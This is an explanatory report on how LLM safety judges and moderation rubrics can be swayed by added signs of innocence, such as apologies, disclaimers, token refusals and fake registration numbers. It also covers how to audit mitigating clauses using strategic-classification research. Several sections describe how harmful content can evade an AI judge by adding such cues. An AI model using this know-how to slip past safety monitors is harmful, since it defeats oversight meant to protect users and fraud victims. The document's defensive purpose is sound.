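The team tested 11 judges from five model families. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy of itself that began with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Each judge's score was the percentage of pairs in which it chose the copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original. In the paper's full results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and GPT-4o-mini 76. Command R Plus showed almost no net preference, at −2, while the smaller Command R scored −49, meaning it tended to choose the original.

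A second test, closer to how researchers use such judges, paired replies from two different models and added an apology to every reply from one model. The apology changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

One small bias can produce all these figures. Suppose a judge's reactions amount to a harm score from 0 to 10, and an apology lowers it by 0.5.

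- **A reply against its own copy.** The original scores 8.0 and the copy 7.5. Nothing else separates them, so the judge prefers the copy every time, and the preference is 100%.
- **Two different replies.** One scores 8.0 and the other 6.0. The apology lowers the first to 7.5, which doesn't change the choice. It matters only when the two replies are within half a point of each other.
- **A yes-or-no verdict.** The judge flags anything at 5.0 or above. The fall from 8.0 to 7.5 changes nothing, and only replies that originally scored from 5.0 up to 5.5 flip.

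A flip rate therefore depends on how much the cue moves the judge and how many harmful items are close to the threshold, whereas a preference between near-identical texts depends almost entirely on whether the cue moves the judge at all.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had judges compare answers in pairs and also score each one separately from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the rejected answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but no better. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scores.

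The judges also rarely called ties when comparing answers that followed their instructions equally well. They did so in only 2–7% of comparisons, but gave the same answers identical scores 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately. If a judge doesn't call a tie, an irrelevant feature may be the only difference it can use to choose between the answers.

Judges' verdicts on the same pair of answers vary even when no cues are added. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The models' separate scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average, so there was little to choose between them. Yagubyan calls this 13.6% a "flip rate", but here it counts as a noise floor.

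Graded scores may be less stable than yes-or-no verdicts because a small change in the judge's assessment can move a grade without reaching the threshold for a different verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the layout, wording and length of texts and gave them to four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yes-or-no verdicts on safety were fairly stable, while scores from 1 to 6 for student essays were much less stable. Each of these sets had only ten texts, so one changed verdict moves a result by ten percentage points.

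Another result from *Safer or Luckier?* applies beyond comparisons. The team expected an added reference to an authoritative source to reassure the judges, but it either made no difference or counted against the reply. Rubric authors who guess how a cue will affect a judge may get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size.

The team also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best was a panel of three models chosen partly because their biases opposed each other. It did better than juries of all the larger or all the smaller models, and additions affected it much less than they affected single judges. But it still favoured apologies, probably because two of its three members did, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share.

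### Why ordinary validation misses the problem

Organisations usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of items. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.2 to judge safety and checked it against human annotators on 100 randomly chosen responses. This kind of check can identify a judge that is poor in general, but it won't show much about how added signs of innocence affect the judge unless the sample happens to contain harmful items with convincing ones.

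GPT-4o-mini would have passed such a check in *Style Over Substance*. With the general rubric, it flagged 97% of the harmful replies in their original form. With the token refusal added, it flagged 78% of the same replies. It no longer flagged 58 of the replies it had caught before, though it newly flagged two others.

A validation sample can favour judges that respond to added cues. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a set in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge that responds to apologies and ignores harm would agree with people most of the time. In their own tests, Llama 3 70B agreed with people more often than almost any other judge, at 71%, but strongly preferred apologies. Command R Plus agreed only 62% of the time, the joint lowest figure, but apologies hardly affected its judgments. A sample of adverts could have the same problem if the honest firms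 in it include disclaimers more often than the fraudulent ones do.

Judges can also fail because the items they judge in use differ from those in the sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for several AI models' replies to harmful requests, many of them produced with methods for getting around a model's safety training. Four specialised judges that had done well in earlier validation performed only slightly better than guessing on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. How hard a reply was to judge varied with the model that wrote it, the method used and the subject.

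The result is less general than "a coin flip" suggests. The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling everything would have cost too much. Human labellers judged 5,205 of these replies harmless and 1,437 harmful. The set therefore leaves out harmless replies that any judge would clear and harmful ones that the first judge missed. It is good evidence of false alarms on difficult items, but weak evidence of how often added cues make judges miss harmful replies.

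The study's more relevant finding for added cues is that, on some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. A company that treats a second judge's agreement as confirmation may only be repeating the first judge's mistake.

That risk also applies when one model provides the labels for testing another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a rubric that counts working instructions as harmful regardless of disclaimers or fictional framing, much like the content-only rubric for GPT-4o-mini. The paper tests judges against labels from Claude Opus 4.8 on 820 pairs of requests and replies, and GPT-4o matched 94% of those labels. If the same additions misled both models, their shared errors would count as agreement.

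### What is known about newer models

The largest effects come from old or small models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, as do most of the judges in *Safer or Luckier?* and *Know Thy Judge*. *Style Over Substance* used small and mid-sized versions of each company's models to save money, and Gao left testing of the leading commercial models to later work. By late 2026, researchers were using judges such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of these studies measures how added signs of innocence affect a frontier model's yes-or-no verdicts, so 19.9% is not an estimate for such a model.

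Companies still use small models to keep costs down, so Weng and colleagues mainly tested low-cost models, one from each of four companies, and added the larger GPT-5.6-sol for comparison. They changed the rubric and not the items, so they did not test additive evasion, but their results bear directly on mitigating clauses. In one version, they moved the exceptions out of the individual rules and grouped them at the start, keeping the meaning the same. Beyond the changes expected from noise, this flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The position of an exception can therefore change how much it affects the verdict.

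GPT-5.6-sol showed no flips beyond its noise floor when the team moved the exceptions or reworded the rubric. That suggests larger models are steadier, though one model is weak evidence. Its noise floor was 6.3%, among the highest in the study, so its verdicts on individual items were still far from stable.

Another group, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), got a similar result with irrelevant text in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They added explanations of terms unrelated to the request, and the overall performance of 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, hardly changed. Random padding seems to have little effect on judges, as with spam filters. But an explanation of an unrelated slang word isn't a sign of innocence, so the test doesn't show how a relevant and reassuring claim would affect judges.

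The same study found that judges often stick to the definition of safety they learned in training, even when a rubric gives a different one. In contrast, the judges tested by Weng and colleagues changed 32–71% of their verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, when a lenient rubric replaced a strict one. The type of rubric change may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues altered only how much risk counted as a violation, while Alloula and colleagues also changed what counted as harmful, for instance by declaring that sexual content was safe. A judge may follow a rubric that adjusts its existing standards but not one that contradicts them, so an instruction to disregard a cue could work well for one cue and badly for another.

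*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested the most recent models with stated purposes, but as assistants answering requests rather than as judges. It put one of four explanations, such as a lab assignment or a security test for a client, before 50 cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model changed little. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive. It refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an explanation, and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but adding an explanation also made it less willing to help with legitimate ones, and its compliance with those fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

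## Deciding how much each excuse should count

Rubric authors control which excuses the rubric rewards and how many points each one earns, but they have little control over how a model reacts to reassuring text that no rule mentions. Authors who base the points on past cases will often set them too high, because nobody had a reason to fake the excuse when those cases occurred. They can correct this by auditing the rubric one mitigating clause at a time.

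### The clause audit

The auditor first lists every rule that can lower a verdict, including explicit deductions, early exits, exceptions and instructions such as "if in doubt, choose the lower rating". The auditor then answers five questions about each rule.

1. What fact does the cue stand for? A registration number stands for the fact that a regulator knows the firm and can act against it. A disclaimer stands for something vaguer, perhaps that the firm is open about risk. If the auditor can't name a fact, the clause probably rewards a style of writing.
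2. Who supplies the cue? Captions, bios and disclaimers come from the sender. The age of an account comes from the platform's own records.
3. What does it cost a dishonest sender to show the cue, and what does it cost an honest one? The cost can be money, time or lost income, if the change makes a scam less effective.
4. Can anyone check the fact before the judge decides? A public register makes a check possible, but only if someone looks the number up.
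5. If the fact were true, would the item do less harm? A real teacher's caption can turn a graphic image into a lesson. But a working phishing page does the same damage whoever wrote it.

A cue that a dishonest sender can add with no effort and that nobody can check should not lower the risk score. A cue that is hard to fake can still lower it somewhat. A large deduction requires a verified fact that makes the item less harmful, and it should offset only the harms that the fact affects. This procedure doesn't work for an instruction to judge the overall impression, because the instruction names no cue to weigh. The rubric's author can only test that instruction or remove it.

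Facts that people report about themselves are especially easy to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. The question led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey so that they would seem less wealthy. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget, and there were anecdotal reports of families hiding assets and borrowing children.

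### How a cue stops being evidence

Suppose a judge screens 1,000 items, of which 50 are harmful. A cue appears in 60% of the harmless items (570) and 10% of the harmful ones (5). Of the 575 items with the cue, only 0.9% are harmful, compared with 5% of all items. On these figures, a large deduction for the cue looks reasonable.

Senders then learn that the cue helps, and they add it to more harmful items until 55% have it. Nothing else changes.

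| | Harmful items with the cue | Harmless items with the cue | Share harmful, with the cue | Share harmful, without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before senders respond | 5 | 570 | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| After senders respond | 27.5 | 570 | 4.6% | 5.6% |

An item with the cue now has a 4.6% chance of being harmful. That is almost the same as the base rate, the 5% of all items that are harmful, which the author knew without looking at the cue. The author can also no longer infer much from the cue's absence.

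In a naive Bayes spam filter, the cue's weight would go from log₂(0.10/0.60) = −2.6 to log₂(0.55/0.60) = −0.1. A rubric that still subtracts 2.6 points subtracts about 2.5 too many. If senders put the cue on more than 60% of harmful items, it becomes weak evidence of harm.

Honest senders may also add the cue, but this doesn't cause missed cases. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that when someone changes something to get a favourable verdict, the verdict is an error only if they didn't deserve it.

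The rubric's author can't find the 55% in past data, because senders respond to the clause only once it exists. Estimating how hard the cue is to add is a better way to predict how many senders will respond.

### A game in which people respond to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem as a game. In its example, a school uses the number of books in an applicant's home to help decide whom to admit, because that number is closely related to success at school. Parents who learn about the rule can buy an attic full of unread books.

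The game has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a classifier f, which accepts a case (+1) or rejects it (−1). Contestant sees the rule and can change the case's features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, so Contestant changes the case only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants the verdict on the changed case to match the right answer for the original one.

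Jury announces its rule first and can't change it afterward, so it should choose the rule with Contestant's response in mind. Suppose a book costs 0.02 on the same scale. A family can then afford to add almost 100 books, so a school that wants families who already own 150 has to ask for about 250.

Rules usually involve several features. Hardt and colleagues show that if changing each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit, Jury loses nothing by making each feature's weight proportional to that effort. A feature that takes no effort to change then gets no weight, however well it predicted the outcome before. The result assumes that the effort is the same for everyone and that everyone responds perfectly, so it can help identify which clauses deserve suspicion but shouldn't be used as a formula for setting points.

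The researchers also tried the approach on 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people recommend places. They gave each of 15 features a cost that reflected how much income a spammer would lose by changing it. Adding words or capital letters had a cost of 0.1 per unit. Removing web links, phone numbers or email addresses had a cost of 1, because spam is of little use if readers can't reach the seller.

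Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost estimates were partly wrong. Combining the costs with the standard classifier's learned weights often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. But the researchers simulated the spammers' responses and chose cost values they call "rather arbitrary". The test shows that rough costs can help, but it is weak evidence of what real spammers would do.

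Adverts also have some features that a fraudster can change easily and others that the fraud depends on. A fraudster can add a disclaimer and lose no customers, but removing the payment instructions would stop the money coming in. A rubric should therefore rely mainly on features the fraud needs to work. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people also try to game rules they can't see, so keeping the rubric secret isn't a substitute.

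### Why the best weight is lower than the data support

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a score should give to a feature that people can inflate. The decision-maker sees a number x and wants to know η, the value x would have had without manipulation. The score is βx plus a constant, where β is the weight. People respond to that weight:

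x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the feature is to inflate, and γ measures how able or willing a person is to inflate it. For a search engine, η could be a website's real relevance and γ its owner's skill at getting pages to rank higher. A larger weight leads to more inflation, and because the amount differs from person to person, x becomes a worse guide to η.

In their main numerical example, m is 1, and η and γ vary equally but independently. The average squared error is then

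(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from paying too little attention to real differences between people, and the second is the error from manipulation. The formula gives these results for four ways of choosing the weight:

| How the decision-maker chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use data from before anyone responded | 1 | 1.00 |
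| Refit to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the best weight in advance and keep it | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the feature completely is as bad as ignoring it. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for manipulation at all, and the last step, from 0.68 to 0.59, adds much less. A rubric author can therefore benefit without a precise weight.

The best weight is below 0.68 because a small reduction from that point barely worsens the fit, but it gives people less reason to inflate x and so makes the data more accurate. The lower weight is hard to keep. Once people respond to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 fits the new data best, and an analyst who looks only at those data will recommend an increase.

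A sign of innocence may look reliable because the rubric gives so little credit for it that few fraudsters bother to add it. If the rubric's author then deducts more from the risk score for that sign, fraudsters have a reason to start adding it.

The exact weights depend on the example's assumptions. In fraud screening, for instance, willingness to fake a cue is probably related to dishonesty. Frankel and Kartik prove that even then, the best weight is lower than the refitted one. They find that the best weight falls towards zero as manipulation becomes very easy. They suggest reducing weights most for the features that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, could rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using now.

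Yes-or-no cues can be worse than the model suggests. If everyone inflated a number by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract that amount. But a disclaimer is either present or absent, so once every advert has one, disclaimers no longer help tell adverts apart.

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. If honest and dishonest senders gain equally when the judge believes the claim, both will make it, and the judge learns nothing from it.

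A claim that takes effort to make can be informative if honest people can make it more easily than dishonest ones. Frankel and Kartik trace this condition to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work. A firm that has traded for ten years can produce ten years of accounts with little extra work, whereas a new fraudulent firm would have to forge them. The audit covers how hard a cue is for both groups to produce, because a cue that is equally hard for everyone may keep out as many honest senders as dishonest ones.

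Whether the fact reduces harm matters for a different reason. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes features that help cause an outcome from those that are only associated with it. When people adapt to a rule, the relationship between the associated features and the outcome changes, but decisions based on the causal features can remain accurate. In an investment advert, a disclaimer is only associated with honesty, but a payment method that lets customers get their money back limits their losses. If a fraudster actually switches to that method to earn a deduction, the victims are better off.

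### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) tested decision rules on people who could earn money by gaming them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how each person used their phone. The app imitated ones that offer small loans based on phone use. Fraudsters already exploit such apps. Bloomberg reported that one man spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in a day.

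The experiment lasted about 16 weeks. In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid them based on one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. This let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. The number of texts sent responded to payment 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

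In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them either a standard rule, fitted to normal phone use, or a robust rule that also accounted for the estimated costs. Some participants saw the exact formula, while others saw only the goal.

The standard rule for income subtracted 0.395 US cents per text sent and added 0.625 cents per call made. The robust rule reduced the weight on texts by almost three-quarters, to 0.107 cents, and moved some of that weight to evening texts, which were slightly harder to change. It reduced the weight on calls by only 13%, to 0.542 cents, because calls were about 14 times as hard to change as texts.

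When participants could see the formula, the robust rule cut the typical payment error by 5%, from $3.68 under the standard rule to $3.48. Across all the characteristics tested, the robust rules did 12% better. Revealing the formula made the standard rules 17% less accurate on average and the robust ones 6% less accurate. When the formula stayed hidden, the two kinds of rule performed almost equally well.

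The income result comes from only 90 weekly observations for one rule and 74 for the other. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule was good at identifying high earners. The experiment is better evidence that costs can improve a rule than of how large the improvement would be elsewhere. (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) have since retitled the study *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.)

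The team also simulated two simpler remedies. Dropping the features that people could change most easily sometimes made the rule worse, because some of those features were also among the most useful. The audit therefore lowers the points for a cue that is moderately hard to fake and removes them only when faking takes almost no effort. Refitting the standard rule each time people responded brought it close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but then it deteriorated. The rule that predicted intelligence ended up less accurate than it had been before any refitting.

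Most rubric authors can't run an experiment to measure how hard each feature is to change, so they will have to estimate it. The researchers asked 171 people, from academics to online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. The difficulty estimates implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values. Even so, a rule built on these estimates did substantially better in simulation for one characteristic and slightly worse for the other. In a separate simulation with invented data, a standard rule's error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded to it. A robust rule had an error of 1.94 with the correct difficulty values, and 10.83 when the values were double what they should have been and left out how changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change.

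An auditor can look for a market price instead of guessing what manipulation costs. Björkegren and colleagues cite an investigation that found 1,000 Instagram likes on sale for $6 and 1,000 Twitter retweets for $25. Prices like these need regular updating, partly because a rule can change what manipulation costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models this possibility. If a rubric starts to reward old accounts, for example, people may start to sell them.

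### What stricter rules cost honest people

The school that raises its requirement from 150 books to 250 keeps out families that bought books for the occasion. But a family that has always owned 150 now has to buy 100 more to get in. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden of a rule. They define it as the average of the lowest cost that each deserving person would have to pay for acceptance:

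social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that the rule accepts | the person deserves acceptance ]

Milli and colleagues start with the rule that would be most accurate if nobody gamed it. If people do game it, the institution can often become more accurate by raising the threshold. They prove that any such gain also increases the social burden. The proof assumes that it is harder to look like a stronger candidate, so a higher threshold can never make acceptance easier.

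The burden can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the threshold widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how hard it was to gain each extra point, but the gap grew at every level of difficulty they tried. Even two groups with identical scores would bear different burdens if one found it harder to raise its scores.

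Rubrics can have similar effects. In an example from Milli and colleagues, grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness, but may also mean the applicant is not a native speaker. A clause that rewards a professional tone would favour firms that can pay a copywriter, and one that requires a registration number would count against honest firms that don't need a licence.

This is a good reason not to make every rule as strict as possible, and Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold somewhere between ignoring gaming and suppressing it completely. It is a weaker reason to keep lowering the risk score for cues that take no effort to add. Their measure counts only the people the institution judges, but a missed investment fraud also harms the people who send money. More serious harm to them justifies more inconvenience to honest advertisers.

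A rubric author can also reduce the burden on firms without giving credit for unsupported claims, for example by having the organisation look a firm up in a public register instead of asking it to send documents. Before removing a deduction, the auditor should count how many honest items pass only because of it. A large number may mean the rubric gives too many points to a sign of fraud that is also common among honest firms.

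### The advert rubric after an audit

The invented advert rubric subtracted 2 points for a risk disclaimer and 3 for a stated registration number. After the audit, it subtracts nothing for the disclaimer. It still subtracts 3 points for registration, but only if someone confirms that the number is real and belongs to the advertiser. If the advert guarantees returns, it subtracts nothing for registration, because being registered doesn't make that promise true.

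The fraudulent advert with a disclaimer and a made-up number now scores 7 instead of 2, with 4 points for guaranteed returns and 3 for cryptocurrency. That is above the threshold of 5, so the judge flags it. The honest firm with a real deadline, payment in cryptocurrency and a valid registration scores 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 and still passes. A registered firm that guarantees returns and takes cryptocurrency used to pass with 4 points, but now scores 7.

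The new rubric also creates a false alarm. An honest firm that needs no registration, accepts cryptocurrency and has a real deadline used to pass with 3 points if it included a disclaimer. It now scores 5, and the judge flags it. If such firms are common, the author could give urgency fewer than 2 points, though this would also help fraudsters who set false deadlines.

The table gives the reasons for these decisions. It also covers the early exit for free courses and the exception for educational material.

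| Question | Risk disclaimer | Stated registration number | Early exit for a free course | Exception for educational material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fact does the cue stand for? | The firm is open about risk | A regulator has registered the firm | The advertiser isn't asking for money | The advert teaches and doesn't sell |
| Who supplies it? | The advertiser | The advertiser states it, but the regulator holds the record | The advertiser | The advertiser |
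| What does it cost a dishonest advertiser? | Nothing | Nothing to invent or copy a number, much more to obtain one | Little, if the course leads to a paid scheme | Nothing, if a new label is enough |
| What does it cost an honest advertiser? | Almost nothing | Little extra if already registered, otherwise fees and paperwork | The price it could have charged | Nothing |
| Can anyone check it? | Only that the text is there | Yes, in the regulator's register | Partly, by following the link | Partly, from what the advert asks people to do |
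| Would the fact reduce the harm? | Hardly, since victims lose the same money | Partly, since the regulator can act against the firm | Not if the course recruits people for a fraud | Only if the advert doesn't steer people to an investment |
| Decision | 0 points | −3 after a check, or 0 if the advert guarantees returns | Remove the exit and apply every rule | Keep it only for adverts that promote no investment |

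## Telling a real excuse from an added one in content moderation and fraud screening

A rubric with no exceptions based on the sender's own words would also remove a lot of honest speech. In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on five posts that Meta had taken down because they contained slurs. In one, a drag queen on a Greek podcast used a slur for gay men to describe themselves. Another told the story of a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose name includes a word also used as a caste slur. According to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), the company accepted that the removals were mistakes and restored all five posts after the Board raised the cases. Meta's rules already allowed slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way. That exception didn't prevent the mistakes, but Meta would have had no grounds for correcting them without it.

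Judges also make mistakes when a rule is too short to separate what it bans from what it allows. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg gave nine platforms' hate speech rules to CoPE, a model built to apply written policies. Snapchat's short rule bans content that demeans people or promotes discrimination on grounds such as immigration status. Under three versions of that rule, CoPE removed a statement that only criticised immigration policy, and its confidence in such mistakes reached 79%. Karg attributes these mistakes to the wording, which does little to help the model tell criticism of a policy from an attack on people. The test used a small set of statements written for it and doesn't measure what Snapchat itself removes.

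### Exceptions in current platform rules

The table below quotes exceptions from YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* and X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), and lists the evidence each platform asks for.

| Exception | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Education | YouTube may allow hate speech with "additional educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic context" | Context in the video's own pictures or sound |
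| News | Meta lets people share someone else's speech to "report on it" | A clear intention |
| Condemnation | X takes no action if the context is "clearly non-abusive" and meant to counter abuse | The wider conversation, and sometimes the targeted person's account |
| Satire | Meta requires that "the violating elements of the content are being satirized" or attributed to someone else | What the joke mocks or criticises |
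| Reclaimed slurs | Meta allows slurs "used self-referentially or in an empowering way" | A clear intention |

YouTube publishes the most detailed test for exceptions. In December 2025 it expanded its criteria in the rules on hate speech, self-harm, misinformation and several other subjects (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). YouTube first checks whether a video breaks a rule, and only then whether it has enough context for an exception, so an apparent excuse doesn't end the review before the violation is assessed.

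YouTube also considers where the context appears. Comments, tags and channel descriptions may not count, because viewers don't always see them. For hate speech, graphic violence and other high-risk subjects, the context has to be in the video or audio, so that it stays with the video when another website embeds it.

This requirement works even if the uploader is insincere. Suppose someone posts footage of a violent robbery to shock people and, only to keep the video up, adds narration about where it happened and why it matters. Viewers still hear the narration, and YouTube reasons that such facts can make graphic footage less harmful. YouTube even advises uploaders to add several kinds of context when in doubt. For most mitigating clauses, that advice would invite people to evade the rule by adding signs of innocence, but here the addition can reduce the harm.

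YouTube warns that simply telling viewers not to try something at home may not earn an exception without an explanation of how they could get hurt. It also lists content that may stay banned whatever the context, including bomb-making instructions, private addresses, offers of prohibited sales and spam. Adding a chemistry lesson to bomb-making instructions, for example, doesn't make them any harder to use.

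Satire and reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the exception depends on what the speaker means. Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023) records that in a 2021 case the company allowed no hate speech "even in the context of satire". Meta now allows more satire, but labeling a post "satire" isn't enough to qualify. The reviewer has to work out whether the post mocks a hateful idea or uses a joke to repeat it.

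Meta may remove a post that uses a reclaimed slur if the speaker's intention is unclear, but the Oversight Board has noted that users don't have to state their intention explicitly. A rubric that required such a statement would wrongly flag many people who use a slur about themselves, because they would never think to explain it. It would also miss people who use the slur as an insult, since they could easily add an explanation.

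### How judges treat reclaimed slurs

A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether judges recognise this, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses and the rest were derogatory.

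The researchers tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems. They measured agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, and nearly every system scored below zero for the slur against Black people. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and they did so only when given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

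Some systems also seemed not to follow their own policies. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use within a group does neither. Yet the model often flagged reclaimed posts and put them in the same hate category as derogatory ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but it was a poor fit for this task because it was designed for conversations between people and AI systems.

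The result for Google's ShieldGemma matters most to rubric authors because the model's policy is part of the prompt, where anyone can edit it. The model returns the probability that a post violates the policy, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. When they added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed language, but also by 0.06 for derogatory posts.

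The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in the scores the model gave posts, since it had been flagging too many, and they warn that the drop could cause more missed cases. Scores fell twice as much for reclaimed posts, so the exception may have helped the model distinguish them a little. But the exception also made the model more lenient towards posts it wasn't meant to cover, and an overall accuracy score would have shown only the improvement.

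Among the other models, definitions improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Gemma 2, but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. They also introduced the word "reclamatory", which wasn't in the basic prompt. For the slur against Black people, it became the most distinctive word in the models' reasons for calling a post *derogatory*. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge has applied an exception properly just because its explanation uses the exception's vocabulary.

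The human labellers were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which gave them an important advantage over the models. The basic prompt gave the models no information about the author. The prompt with definitions included the same assumption the labellers were given, which may account for some of the improvement. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may read context better, but no model can determine a speaker's identity from a post that doesn't reveal it.

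### Why a written policy may not be enough

Neumann and colleagues argue that better wording alone can't solve this problem. Moderators traditionally discuss hard cases, learn how a community uses words and change their minds on appeal. When a company gives a model the policy as a prompt, it compresses that work into one text. The researchers want companies to test how much changes to the prompt affect verdicts, tell users how the system works and let them challenge decisions. They also argue that language models should only assist the people who make decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a mistake.

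Chance and Chang suggest that platforms use human reviewers only for decisions where the meaning depends on who is speaking, and automate the rest. They also want the affected communities to help write the policy. This approach would probably be more accurate for reclaimed slurs, but it costs money and requires reviewers who know the community. Meta is instead shifting towards AI review.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, agree with the diagnosis but try to fix the problem with more detailed rules. Their system, LEDGER, leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a "playbook" of about ten rules, which a second model writes from the judge's errors on a few hundred labelled examples. The judge checks exceptions before violations. Each rule states when it doesn't apply, and the judge has to name the rule it used, so the researchers can count how many verdicts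 each rule corrected or made wrong.

One set of 500 posts included 137 that mentioned a protected group but weren't hate speech. The judge wrongly labelled 56 of these as hate speech using the policy alone, and 23 with the playbook. On a second set, where the judge had mainly been missing hate speech, the playbook's use raised overall accuracy from 73% to 80%, but false alarms on posts about protected groups rose from 2 out of 27 to 5 out of 27. Twenty-seven posts are too few to give a precise rate, but the increase suggests that a playbook written to catch more harm can also flag more harmless posts.

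The researchers' count also shows that good exceptions are hard to write. On the training examples for the first set, the four exceptions to the hate speech rule corrected 50 wrong verdicts but made 28 correct ones wrong. One exception was wrong more often than right. The stated limits are the most useful part of the design, because exceptions that come first would otherwise end the check early. As with the playbook by Ye and colleagues, the test used existing texts, so it doesn't measure how easily a sender could exploit the exceptions by adding cues.

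### Testing an innocent explanation against account records

Banks also judge excuses, but they often have more information to check them against. A bank's monitoring system raises an alert when a customer's transactions look like money laundering (disguising the source of criminal money). An analyst then dismisses the alert, keeps watching the account or escalates the case for investigation. Most flagged transactions turn out to be harmless, so the analyst spends much of the day looking for innocent explanations.

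In an invented example, a café that usually deposits $12,000 in cash each month deposits $38,000 in June. The owner says it had a stall at a music festival. This explanation is plausible but easy to give, so the analyst asks what else should be in the records if it is true. The café should have bought more food shortly before the festival, paid the organisers a fee and perhaps hired extra staff. Its card payments should have risen too.

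The analyst then looks at the account. A large payment to a food supplier a week before the festival supports the story. But half the extra cash arrived before the festival opened, and the owner sent most of it to a new overseas account within a day. Both facts count against the explanation. The account shows no payment to the organisers, which proves little on its own because someone else may have paid the fee. The analyst can ask for the contract and confirm it with the organisers.

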